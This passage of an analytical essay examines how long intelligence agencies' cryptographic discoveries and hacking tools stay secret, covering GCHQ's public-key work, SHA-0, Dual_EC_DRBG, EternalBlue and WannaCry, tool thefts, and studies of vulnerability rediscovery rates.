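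The secrecy after 1977 is harder to explain. Ellis wrote that his profession reveals its secrets only once "no further benefit can be obtained from continued secrecy". By that test GCHQ could have disclosed its work as soon as RSA was published, but it waited until December 1997. According to the agency's note, relayed in *UK spooks invent RSA* (Gutmann, 1997), Cocks was about to present a new result on RSA at a public conference, so the agency thought it the right moment "to set the record straight". Cocks says they also expected the audience to ask whether he had worked on the early versions. Ellis died shortly before his history came out.

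Even now the record depends on trust. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, complained that GCHQ had posted its old papers on the web but would not provide the originals, so nobody could check whether the papers had been improved later. Diffie accepted the British claim anyway. He had less reason to accept a rival claim from Inman, the NSA director, who said in the early 1980s that his agency had discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s. No evidence for this has appeared, and Inman may have been thinking of the British discovery, since GCHQ had shared its work with its allies. The NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* (2021) honours all three men for the British discovery but credits Ellis with the prime-number method that Ellis himself attributed to Cocks.

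### SHA-0

The NSA also designed the Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA), which NIST issued as a federal standard in May 1993. A hash function reduces a message of any length to a short fingerprint, 160 bits long in SHA's case. Digital signatures depend on hash functions because people sign the fingerprint instead of the whole message. If a forger can make two documents with the same fingerprint, known as a collision, a signature on one is valid for the other. Brute force can find a collision in a 160-bit function in about 2⁸⁰ steps.

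In April 1994 NIST announced that it would correct a "minor flaw" that "government mathematicians" had discovered in the Secure Hash Standard, but said the standard was still highly secure. Someone on a mailing list forwarded the announcement under a blunter title, *Secure Hash Standard (SHS/SHA) Broken by NSA* (1994). In its formal notice that July, *Proposed Revision of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 180, Secure Hash Standard* (1994), NIST conceded that the flaw had made the standard "less secure than had been thought". It did not say what the flaw was. The corrected version, SHA-1, came out in 1995 and differed from the original, now called SHA-0, only by a one-bit shift in one formula.

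As with the S-boxes, outsiders could not tell whether the NSA had strengthened or weakened the design, but this time they found out within a few years. In 1998 Chabaud and Joux published an attack in *Differential Collisions in SHA-0* that needs about 2⁶¹ steps, roughly half a million times fewer than brute force. The attack is no faster than brute force against SHA-1, which they took as strong evidence that the correction had made the standard safer. The Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang had found the same weakness independently in 1997. Chabaud and Joux worked at a French military research centre, so they were outside the NSA but still in government.

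No public evidence proves that the attack in "Differential Collisions in SHA-0" (1998) is the same one the NSA found. It seems likely, because the one-bit rotation that the NSA added to turn SHA-0 into SHA-1 stops the published attack, and the paper mentions reports that the agency had a collision attack of its own.

The secrecy did little harm. Users had a repaired standard about three years before anyone published an attack on the old one, and the flawed version had been in force for only two years, so little needed replacing. The NSA kept its method of attack secret but published the fix. Anyone could see exactly where the problem was by comparing the two versions, but specialists still took three or four years to develop an attack from that hint.

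### Flame

In May 2012 researchers found an espionage program, Flame, on computers in the Middle East. Once inside a network, it spread to other Windows machines disguised as a Microsoft security patch (Fillinger, 2013, *Reconstructing the Cryptanalytic Attack behind the Flame Malware*). Windows checks that an update carries a valid digital signature, so Flame's makers forged one using a collision in MD5, an older hash function.

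When Marc Stevens, of the Dutch research institute CWI, examined Flame's forged signature with software he had written for the purpose, he found an unpublished variant of the MD5 collision attack. He told CWI that designing it had taken "world-class cryptanalysis". He had assumed that Flame's makers copied his own method, which he had used in 2008 to break the security of encrypted web connections and which had been public since June 2009. Fillinger and Stevens (2015) later reconstructed more of the attack in *Reverse-Engineering of the Cryptanalytic Attack Used in the Flame Super-Malware*. They knew of no earlier case of anyone reconstructing a real-world attack that came from outside academia.

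The forged signature proves that somebody had unpublished cryptanalysis and used it. That a government was responsible is an inference from the skill involved, the targets and press reports. The cryptographer Matt Blaze thought the finding pointed to a large state, but according to Network Computing, he also expected agencies to be "very reluctant" to risk a new technique by putting it in malware. Perhaps the makers valued the operation more than the technique, or had better techniques in reserve.

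Flame is weak evidence of a long lead over public research, because researchers had published a comparable attack about three years before anyone found the malware. Its makers benefited mostly because part of Microsoft's signing system still relied on MD5 after the algorithm's weakness was public knowledge.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and Juniper

In the cases so far, an agency made a discovery and kept it secret, but the NSA is suspected of planting the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG. This random number generator supplies the unpredictable numbers that other programs turn into keys, so anyone who can predict its output can work out the keys. NIST included it in a standard in 2006, with two fixed values, P and Q, that the NSA had supplied without saying where they came from.

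In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, showed at a conference that whoever chose P and Q could have kept a secret number linking them. Anyone with that number could take a small sample of the generator's output and predict everything it produced next. The researchers were careful not to accuse anyone of having kept such a number. The generator stayed in the standard for years and was the default in one of the security company RSA's products. In September 2013 The New York Times, citing documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that agency memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST then advised people to stop using the generator and later removed it from the standard.

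Shumow and Ferguson showed mathematically that the design allows a backdoor. The unexplained values and the leaked documents strongly suggest that the NSA built one, but this is an inference. Nobody has published the secret number, and the agency has not admitted to having it.

This was a pure NOBUS ("nobody but us") design, because a stranger who found the weakness still couldn't use it without the number. It failed at Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, in a way its designers may not have considered. Juniper used Dual_EC_DRBG in ScreenOS, the software on its NetScreen devices, which companies use to link their offices over encrypted connections. Juniper had replaced the standard's Q with its own, and in 2012 an intruder got into the company's code and replaced it again.

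Juniper found the unauthorised code in December 2015. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2016) took the software apart and described two changes in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*. One let the intruder log in to the devices remotely. The other replaced the value of Q, which let someone who could record a customer's encrypted traffic read it. The second change required no new spying code, because the generator already had a place for a secret number. Juniper has not said how the intruder got in, and nobody has publicly proved who it was. Whether or not the NSA ever used the weakness, Juniper's customers were exposed to someone else's use of it for about three years.

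### Are the agencies decades ahead?

The table gives the gap for each secret, in years. For Enigma, "outsiders had it" means that the public learned of the break.

| Secret | Insiders had it | Outsiders had it | Gap | Insiders' role became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking of Enigma | 1940 (Britain) | 1974 | 34 | 1974 |
| Idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | 6 | 1997 |
| Method now called RSA | 1973 | 1977 | 3 | 1997 |
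| Differential cryptanalysis (DES) | 1974 | 1990 | 16 | 1994 |
| Flaw in SHA-0 | 1994 or earlier | 1997–98 | 3–4 | 1994 |
| Flame's MD5 variant | 2012 or earlier | 2012 | unknown | unconfirmed |
| Dual_EC_DRBG weakness | 2006 or earlier | 2007 | about 1 | 2013, from leaks |
| Juniper's altered Q | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | intruder unidentified |

Only the Enigma secret lasted at least twenty years. The British were hiding an event, their breaking of the cipher, which historians could not rediscover by doing mathematics, and hardly anyone was trying to break Enigma traffic after the war. Among the mathematical discoveries, the one involving DES had the longest gap between secret and public discovery, and the other gaps were six years or less. GCHQ's work looks decades ahead only if one counts from 1970 to its announcement in 1997, when the publicly discovered version was already in use around the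 world.

The insiders were also behind on some things. Ellis admits that nobody at GCHQ had anticipated the knapsack scheme, an early public-key method that turned out to be weak. Schneier (1998) notes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ made a bigger omission by missing digital signatures, which turned out to be among the most useful consequences of its own public-key idea. IBM's design rules for DES, which the NSA had reviewed, did not stop linear cryptanalysis.

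The gaps seem to shrink over time, but the table would look much the same if the agencies were as far ahead as ever, because recent secrets can appear in it only if they were short-lived. A discovery that an agency made in 2000 and outsiders took thirty-four years to match could not enter the table before 2034. A real decline would make sense, since hardly any civilians studied ciphers in 1974, and by the late 1990s two groups could find the same flaw in SHA-0 within a year of each other. But the later rows are weak evidence about the longest leads that exist today.

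Agencies also have some choice over which discoveries become public. GCHQ announced a triumph, and British officials promoted Ultra when they wanted to look competent. No agency has published a list of discoveries that university researchers made before it did, which would be needed to show how often academics were ahead.

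## How often do secret attack tools leak?

An agency can usually decide when to announce a mathematical discovery, but it has much less control over when its software tools become public. One employee can carry the files out of the building, and each time the agency uses a tool, it sends most of a copy to someone else's computer. The costliest known leak was of EternalBlue, which the NSA used to break into computers running Microsoft Windows.

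### EternalBlue

In May 2017 The Washington Post reported that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years. *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, in IBTimes UK, repeated two former officials' comments to the Post. One called the intelligence from EternalBlue "unreal", and the other said that if a target had noticed the tool and turned it against the United States, the entire Department of Defense would have been vulnerable. Some of the agency's staff wanted to tell Microsoft about the flaw, according to SC Magazine. So at least some of the people involved knew that EternalBlue failed the NOBUS ("nobody but us") test, but the agency kept it because it was so useful.

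In August 2016 an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some NSA tools for attacking network firewalls and offered to auction the rest. The Intercept, a news site, found that a string of characters in the code also appeared in an unpublished NSA manual among Snowden's documents, which showed the files were genuine.

Nobody has publicly established how the group got the tools. Fortune (2016) reported that James Bamford, a journalist who has long covered the NSA, theorised that an agency employee had stolen them. Experts dated the files to October 2013, some months after Snowden fled, and the code had not turned up in his archive. People close to the investigation told Reuters a different story, summarised by The Hacker News, a security news site. They said an NSA operative had carelessly left the tools on a remote server after an operation, and Russian hackers had found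 them there. Reuters also reported that the agency learned of the mistake soon afterwards, watched for signs of anyone else using the tools, saw none, and did not warn the companies whose products were at risk.

The Shadow Brokers advertised a set of Windows tools in January 2017. Around then the NSA told Microsoft about the flaws the tools exploited, though it reportedly did not tell the public. Microsoft postponed its February patches and on 14 March released a fix for every version of Windows it still supported. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published the tools.

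These tools exploited eight Windows flaws, according to a tally Schneier posted that July. Microsoft had patched three by the time of the presumed theft in 2012 or 2013. It fixed a fourth in 2014 after someone used it in an attack. It fixed the other four, including the one EternalBlue used, only after the NSA told it about them in early 2017.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

On Friday 12 May 2017, four weeks after the release, a program called WannaCry started using EternalBlue to spread between Windows computers. It locked each computer's files and demanded a ransom. Britain's National Audit Office reported in its *Investigation* (2017) that WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Others counted 300,000 computers or 150 countries. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, limited its spread that evening by setting off a kill switch in the program. In December the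 White House blamed North Korea. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, wrote that the attack had "cost billions", according to Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017).

The total is unclear. The Loop, a political science blog, cites a $4 billion estimate from the risk modelling firm Cyence, while The Express Tribune reported $8 billion from the same firm.

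The best-documented victim is England's National Health Service (NHS), where WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and ambulances. It locked 34 trusts out of their devices. The other 46 had other disruptions, for example because they shut down email as a precaution and went back to pen and paper. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Five hospital trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England recorded 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated from the usual number of follow-up visits that the total was about 19,500.

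Nobody collected the costs at the time, so the official figure was estimated later. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) gives £92 million, made up of £19 million in lost care and £73 million in computer support. The department called both parts approximate, and it based most of the second on assumptions about how much repair work each organisation had needed. Researchers at Imperial College London put the hospitals' lost activity much lower, at almost £6 million. They counted 13,500 cancelled outpatient appointments, 139 of them for patients with suspected cancer, according to Alford's *NHS cyber-attacks could delay life-saving care and cost millions*.

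On 27 June another program, NotPetya, appeared in Ukraine, where attackers had hidden it in an update to widely used tax software. It permanently destroyed data. EuRepoC (2023), a European database of cyber incidents, lists interruptions to Ukrainian banks, power companies, airports and the metro, followed by damage to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk, the drug maker Merck and the Russian oil company Rosneft. Maersk alone lost $300 million, but the security firm ESET placed 80% of the damage in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018).

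American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020, and none has stood trial. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) reports that three of the victims together lost nearly $1 billion. One of them, a Pennsylvania hospital group, went about a week without the computers it relied on for surgery, heart care and radiology.

NotPetya's total cost is usually put at $10 billion, a figure that Bateman uses in a study of cyber insurance and that EuRepoC traces to the White House. It became public when Bossert confirmed it to Wired after leaving office, without an account of how officials had calculated it. The cost may also be less exceptional than it sounds. The Loop estimates that the average major cyber event of the past 25 years cost $14.8 billion, and nearly all of those losses came before 2008. However, a total based only on the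 companies that NotPetya hit directly would be too low. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found that disruption to those companies' customers amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold.

### What would earlier disclosure have changed?

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed the government for stockpiling flaws and compared the leak to "the U.S. military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen" (Fortune, 2017). The comparison understates the problem in one respect, because the military would notice a missing missile but might not notice that its software had been copied. The NSA's defenders replied that the agency had warned Microsoft before the tools became public, and that American officials had then urged people to install the patch.

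Microsoft released the patch 59 days before WannaCry. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national computer systems, sent critical alerts about the patch in March and April. Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected was still running an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have installed the patch for free. The government had no formal way to check whether anyone had acted on the alerts. Before the attack, inspectors assessed computer security at 88 NHS trusts, and all of them failed.

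The evidence from the NHS shows only that two months was too short, not that disclosure would have made no difference. If the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012, hospitals would have had five years. Some would still have missed the patch, but many computers would have received it through routine updates or been replaced by newer ones that already had it. A patch released before April 2014, when Microsoft stopped supporting Windows XP, would also have covered XP. Microsoft didn't release an XP patch to the general public until the day after WannaCry struck.

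The strongest evidence on the other side is Conficker. Microsoft issued an emergency patch for a serious Windows flaw in October 2008, and within about a month criminals had released Conficker, a worm that exploited it, without needing a stolen government tool. It infected millions of computers, including some belonging to the French navy and Britain's Ministry of Defence, and security firms were still finding hundreds of thousands of infected machines a decade later. Early disclosure of EternalBlue's flaw might have led to a similar worm in 2012.

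Earlier disclosure would probably have made WannaCry much smaller. Its makers used a finished NSA tool and attacked four weeks after it leaked. Without it, they might have built their own from the patch, as Conficker's makers did, but far fewer computers would have been vulnerable by 2017. It's harder to say the same of NotPetya, because it also used passwords it collected to spread to patched computers, and the Russian military would still have wanted to attack Ukraine.

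The NSA could also have kept the tool in 2012 and warned Microsoft as soon as it had reason to think the tool had leaked. It had reason in August 2016, when the Shadow Brokers released their first files, even though those files concerned firewalls and not Windows. If the agency had warned Microsoft that month, it would have lost only a few months' use of a tool that a rival probably already had, and users might have had half a year to install the patch instead of two months.

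### Tools copied while in use

In May 2019 the American security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group it called Buckeye had been using a version of an NSA-linked tool since at least March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers' April 2017 release. Buckeye's targets included organisations in Hong Kong and Belgium. Buckeye broke in through one of the Windows flaws that Microsoft patched in March 2017, but did not use EternalBlue. Symantec thought Buckeye had probably rebuilt the tool from traffic it recorded during an NSA attack on Buckeye's own network.

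That finding qualifies Schneier's tally, which he took to mean that nobody had independently discovered four of the NSA's flaws. He may still be technically right, because copying is not independent discovery, but the distinction did not help the people attacked through those flaws.

Check Point, an Israeli security company, described a second case in February 2021. Microsoft had attributed a Windows exploit to another Chinese group, APT31, but Check Point matched it to an NSA-linked tool from 2013 and concluded that APT31 had cloned that tool in 2014. The group used the clone from 2015 until Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017. Lockheed Martin, an American arms maker, reported the attacks to Microsoft, so APT31 may have been using a copy of an American tool against an American target. Check Point could not tell whether the group had captured the original during an NSA attack on a Chinese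 network or taken it from the NSA's own servers.

Both copies were in use for at least a year before the public knew about them. If outsiders have trouble spotting a captured tool in use, the agency may not find it much easier, because it cannot see what its target has recorded.

A more recent case is an iPhone hacking kit that its developers seem to have named Coruna. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces it through three owners in one year. In February 2025 a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of it against selected targets. That summer a suspected Russian spy group used it on Ukrainians, and at the end of the year Chinese criminals were using the whole kit to steal cryptocurrency. Google does not know how it changed hands, but suspects a market in "second hand" exploits.

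Rocky Cole of iVerify, a phone security company that also studied the kit, called it a potential "EternalBlue moment". CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack* (2026) reports iVerify's view that the kit may have started out as an American government tool. The evidence is suggestive at best. It is mostly that the code is well written and has comments by native English speakers that reminded Cole of inside jokes among American defence contractors. The kit also exploits two flaws used in an earlier attack on the Russian security firm Kaspersky, which the Russian government blamed on the United States. But Kaspersky published its findings on that attack in 2023, so somebody else could have learned from them.

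Coruna affected at least 42,000 devices. Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026) reports that Apple had patched all the iPhone flaws by the time Google saw Coruna in use. Much like the hospitals in 2017, the victims were running outdated software.

### Insiders and intruders

Thefts are better documented than captures, because some of the thieves have stood trial.

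| What the holder lost | When | How | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA documents and tools kept by Nghia Pho | 2010–15 | An employee took them home | Five and a half years in prison (2018) |
| NSA documents (Edward Snowden) | 2013 | A contractor gave them to journalists | US charges in 2013; he lives in Russia |
| NSA tools published by the Shadow Brokers | Probably 2013 | Disputed | No public charges |
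| NSA-linked exploit cloned by APT31 | 2014 | Capture in use, or theft from a server | No public charges over the copying |
| Hacking Team's files and exploits | 2015 | An outside intruder | Italian police never caught the intruder |
| NSA-linked tool copied by Buckeye | 2016 or earlier | Probably capture in use | No public charges over the copying |
| NSA material kept by Harold Martin | Up to 2016 | A contractor took it home | Nine years in prison (2019) |
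| CIA tools published as Vault 7 | 2016 | An employee copied them | 40 years in prison (2024) |
| Exploits sold by Peter Williams | 2022–25 | An executive sold them to a Russian broker | Just over seven years in prison (2026) |

Pho worked on hacking tools for the NSA and told the court that he had taken files home to get more work done. The Hacker News reported his sentence in September 2018. His home computer ran Kaspersky antivirus software, and American newspapers reported that Russian hackers had used it to find the files. Kaspersky said that its program had picked them up automatically, as it would any suspicious file, and that the company had deleted them.

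Martin had hoarded classified material for about twenty years. He had sent odd messages to researchers at Kaspersky, which passed them to the NSA. Some press accounts, including a 2019 article that PROFMEX reposted as *An NSA cyber weapon is reportedly being used against American cities*, treat him as the source of the Shadow Brokers' files. But prosecutors never accused him of giving anything to anyone, and the group kept posting while he was in jail.

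Hacking Team was an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of its files, and within days criminals were using one of its zero-day exploits. The company had much less time than the NSA to repair the damage, because the exploit and the news of the theft became public together.

The CIA's loss is the only one for which part of an internal review is public. WikiLeaks began releasing material on the agency's hacking tools in March 2017 under the name Vault 7, and Senator Ron Wyden released part of a CIA task force's findings in 2020. The task force found that staff had shared administrator passwords, that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives, and that the hacking unit had put building tools ahead of protecting its own systems. It could not determine how much the thief had copied, but estimated between 180 gigabytes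 and 34 terabytes.

The CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks, almost a year after it happened. The task force admitted that if the thief had secretly given the files to a foreign state instead, the agency might still not have known. WikiLeaks held back most of the working code, which is probably why nobody has traced an attack like WannaCry to Vault 7. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft.

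Williams ran Trenchant, a division of the American defence company L3Harris that develops exploits for the US government and its allies. Lawfare notes that he had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, so he had presumably passed the usual security checks. He admitted stealing eight components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker that publicly offers exploits to the Russian government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026) says his employer lost $35 million. Prosecutors claimed the tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices, but did not say which products the exploits worked on, so users cannot check whether they were at risk. CyberScoop reported that the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the broker on the day Williams was sentenced.

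AI companies have had security failures too, though none of the well-documented ones involved a secret vulnerability. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into an internal OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI computing systems, which he had copied to a personal account over about a year.

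### A crude leak rate

Outsiders can't calculate what share of secret attack tools leaks, but they know how many agencies there are, so they can estimate more crudely how often an agency loses tools.

The NSA and the CIA lost attack tools six times during the 2010s: Pho, Martin, the Shadow Brokers, Vault 7 and the two Chinese copies. This count excludes Snowden, who took documents and not working tools, as far as anyone knows. The number of separate losses could be as low as four, if the Shadow Brokers got their files through Pho or Martin and both Chinese groups got their copies from a single capture. Over twenty agency-years, four to six losses give a rate *r* of 0.2 to 0.3 a year for each agency, or about one loss every three to five years.

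If losses come at a steady rate of *r* per year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*). That chance is 63% to 78% over the five years that the NSA used EternalBlue, and 5% to 7% over a 90-day disclosure deadline.

These percentages are the chance that an agency loses any tools at all. The risk to any one tool is lower, because a thief seldom takes everything. If each loss exposed a tenth of the agency's tools, which is only a guess, the chance of losing a particular tool over five years would be 10% to 14%. The rate also depends on the decade chosen, because the 2010s had unusually many known losses. If the two agencies lost nothing else between 2000 and 2025, the rate falls to one loss every nine to thirteen agency-years.

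But this count is a minimum, because it includes only losses that became public. Four of the six did so because someone chose to publish stolen files or because a security company happened to recognise a copy. A theft by a foreign agency that used the tools sparingly would not appear. The count also excludes Flame and Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010. The press has attributed both to the United States, working with Israel, but neither government has acknowledged them. Other countries' agencies are not counted either. Russia and China presumably lose tools as well, but they have no legislator like Senator Wyden to publish the findings.

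### How many people can keep a secret?

David Robert Grimes, a physicist then at Oxford, tried to estimate the risk that any one person leaks a secret in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, a 2016 paper in the journal PLOS ONE. He wanted to show that the hoaxes alleged in conspiracy theories, such as a faked Moon landing, would come out within a few years if they involved hundreds of thousands of people.

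Suppose that each of *N* people has a small chance *p* of revealing the secret in a given year. The chance that at least one does so that year is φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance that the secret is out after *t* years is 1 − e^(−φ*t*). To estimate *p*, Grimes used three secrets that came out: the NSA surveillance programme PRISM, which Snowden exposed; the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left syphilis untreated; and the FBI's faulty forensic evidence. He assumed that each came out when its chance of exposure reached one half. PRISM, with 30,000 people and six years, gives a *p* of about four in a million. The FBI case, with 500 people and six years, gives a value sixty times as high.

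Grimes used the lowest value to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. At that rate, a secret can involve at most 2,521 people if the chance of it coming out within five years is to stay at or below 5%. For the same chance over a century, the limit is about 125 people.

The results depend heavily on the value of *p*. If a hundred people know about a flaw for five years, the PRISM figure gives a 0.2% chance that one of them reveals it, and the FBI figure gives 11%. Three cases are too few to show which figure is more accurate.

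Grimes could only study secrets that had come out, and including ones that are still safe would have lowered his estimate of *p*. But the 30,000 people he counted for PRISM were roughly the NSA's whole workforce, and most of them would not have known about the program, so the true *p* for those who did was probably higher. He also miscalculated the risk for groups that shrink over time. He multiplied the elapsed time by the current year's risk instead of adding up the risk year by year, so in some of his cases the chance that a secret has already come out falls as the people who know it die.

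He also assumed that one person talking is enough to expose a secret, but hardly anyone noticed when the Polish author described the breaking of Enigma in 1967. Ultra is also a fair test of the formula in other ways. If 10,000 people knew the secret, the formula gives it about a one in three chance of lasting from 1945 to 1974, as Ultra did. With 30,000 people, the chance drops to about one in thirty. By the formula, Ultra's survival was somewhere between mildly and very lucky, depending on who is counted as knowing the secret.

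For attack tools, the main gap in Grimes's formula is that it covers only leaks by people who talk. A small team can protect itself well against those, but it is no better protected than a large one against an intruder or a target that records the attack. Three of the losses in the table probably happened in one of those two ways.

Peter Swire, a law professor who had served on President Obama's panel reviewing NSA surveillance, argued in a 2015 paper (previewed in Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*) that secrets which intelligence agencies might once have kept for 25 years or more were coming out much sooner. The law firm Alston & Bird summarises his reasons as the power of modern computing and the internet, the libertarian outlook of many technology workers, and changes in signals intelligence work.

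Swire uses "half-life" as a metaphor and did not measure one. His leading example, the theft of 22 million people's records from the government's personnel office, shows how much a thief can take at once but says little about how long an agency can hide a method. We also can't see recent secrets that are still safe, as with the code-breaking discoveries, so some of the apparent decline in how long secrets last may be an illusion. He does seem to be right that thieves can now take far more at once, since nobody could have carried 34 terabytes of records out of Bletchley Park.

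Swire advised agencies to assume that a secret will come out and to plan for when it does. For a flaw that an agency keeps secret, that would mean preparing a warning to the maker in advance and sending it at the first sign of theft. Later in 2017, the US government revised its rules for deciding which flaws to keep secret, but EternalBlue's victims had needed the warning to go out in 2016.

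## How often does someone else find the same flaw?

Even if an agency never loses a tool, someone else can independently find a flaw it has kept secret. If that almost never happens, the agency can keep a flaw for years at little risk to the public, and reporting it to the maker does little good because attackers were unlikely to find it anyway. If it happens often, others will soon know about the flaw too, and reporting it prevents attacks that would otherwise have happened. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, officials weighing each flaw in good faith would rarely vote to disclose one if rediscovery were rare enough and flaws lasted long enough.

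Published estimates run from under 1% to more than 20%. Much of the gap comes from what the researchers were counting.

### An argument against finding flaws

Rescorla made the sceptical case in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, which he presented at a workshop in 2004 and published in a journal the next year. He imagined a researcher who is the first to find a flaw in a widely used program. If she reports it, the maker releases a patch, and attackers target users who have not installed it. *B* is the damage those attacks do.

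If she keeps quiet, there may be no attacks at all. But a criminal might find the flaw too, and he and his friends would exploit it in private, at a cost *A*, until somebody noticed. The maker would then release a patch, and the cost *B* would follow anyway. If *p* is the chance that a criminal finds the flaw, reporting it lowers the expected cost only when

*p*(*A* + *B*) > *B*

*p* has to be above 50% if the private attacks do as much harm as the public ones, and above 91% if they do a tenth as much. Rescorla expected the private attacks to do less harm, because few people would know about the flaw and heavy use would expose it.

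To estimate *p*, he assumed that people find flaws in random order. The chance of rediscovery then can't be higher than the share of a program's flaws that anyone finds during its lifetime. If that share were large, new discoveries would slow down as a program aged because fewer flaws would be left to find. He looked for a slowdown in 1,391 flaws from a public database and found very little. On his most generous reading, half of a program's flaws would be found in about two and a half years. The data were also consistent with no slowdown at all, in which case *p* would be close to zero and nearly every disclosure would do net harm.

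He added that disclosure could still not be worthwhile even if somebody eventually rediscovered every flaw, because most people would rather suffer a given loss later than now. For disclosure to be worthwhile at a discount rate of 3% a year, attacks that started in private would have to cost 12% more in total than attacks that followed a report. At 12% a year, they would have to cost 52% more.

Rescorla admitted that the database was of poor quality and that people do sometimes rediscover flaws. He also exempted research into new kinds of flaw from his criticism. His weakest assumption seems to be that private attacks are soon discovered. He cited an estimate that a privately discovered flaw becomes public in about a month, but the Chinese group APT31 used its cloned tool for about two years. A spy agency with a few chosen targets can go unnoticed much longer than a criminal gang. Rescorla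 also wrote that automatic patching would lower *B* and make disclosure look better, and many phones and browsers now update themselves.

### Fourteen flaws at Microsoft

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, answered Rescorla by looking for flaws that two people had found separately. Such cases are hard to spot because hardly anyone reports a flaw that is already public, but Microsoft sometimes credited more than one person in the bulletins announcing its patches.

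Between 2002 and 2004 Microsoft credited outsiders with finding 182 flaws. Ozment read the finders' announcements and emailed them to check that they had not worked together. He confirmed 14 independent rediscoveries, or 7.7%, including two flaws that three people had each found. His count covers only the time between the first report of a flaw and its patch. For half of the 14 that period was about three months or less, though for one it was more than two years.

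Ozment also questioned whether the supply of flaws is practically unlimited. He traced 39 flaws over 30 months in version 2.2 of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security. Two of the statistical models he tried fitted the data, one implying that only about four flaws remained and the other about eleven. He acknowledged that models with no decline in the rate of discovery might fit just as well, and with more data he found that the decline began later and was slower than he had first estimated.

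Ozment's 7.7% disproves the claim that rediscovery is negligible. It does not settle the argument under Rescorla's formula, because at that value of *p* private attacks would have to do twelve times as much damage as public ones before disclosure was worthwhile. But *p* covers the whole life of the program, while Ozment's figure covers only the time Microsoft took to write a patch. Ozment also expected his method to undercount rediscoveries.

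### A private stockpile

In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) put the average rediscovery rate for Google's Chrome browser at 4.6%, and they had anecdotal evidence of similar rates for Firefox. They were mainly studying whether browser makers get better value from bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws, or from hiring security staff.

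Browser bounties provide little evidence about the flaws that intelligence agencies keep. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the American research institute RAND, provides more relevant evidence. It uses the records of a private group that develops exploits, covering 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Ablon and Bogart thought the collection resembled what a capable state might hold.

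*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study, examined exploits held by a private group and checked whether anyone outside the group had since published or patched the flaws behind them. Over 14 years, that had happened to about 40% of them. A sensible holder, though, would regularly discard exploits whose flaws had become public, so the study also calculated what share would become public between one check and the next. The median was 5.76% with yearly checks and 0.87% with checks every 90 days, the usual disclosure deadline.

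They then estimated how long an exploit lasts, using the statistical methods doctors use for patient survival. The average was 6.9 years, but a quarter of the exploits lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. None of the features they tested, such as the operating system, the type of flaw, or whether the source code was public, made a statistically significant difference. So an agency can't easily tell from such features which flaws are safe to keep, although with only 127 dated exploits the study could have missed a real effect. A handful of exploits that the group had bought from outsiders lasted 1.4 years on average, perhaps because the sellers had also sold them to others.

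CyberScoop and others reported the 6.9 years and the 5.7% side by side, but the first number implies a much higher yearly risk than the second. Ablon and Bogart assumed a constant risk of discovery, so an average life of 6.9 years means that about 13% of exploits die each year. Part of the difference is that the yearly figure includes exploits whose status nobody knew and flaws that programmers had removed by accident while rewriting the code, while the survival estimate leaves both out. The yearly figure is also a median across periods, and a few years with many discoveries do not change a median much. Using a median matters even more for the 90-day figure, because in many short periods nobody found anything. With 30-day periods the median was zero, though the risk was not. At a constant 13% a year, the chance of discovery over 90 days would be about 3.5%.

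Ablon and Bogart also could not see which flaws other groups were keeping secret. They counted a flaw as dead only when somebody made it public, so one that a foreign agency had found and was secretly using would have counted as alive. They wrote that better information about the flaws other private groups held would improve their estimates.

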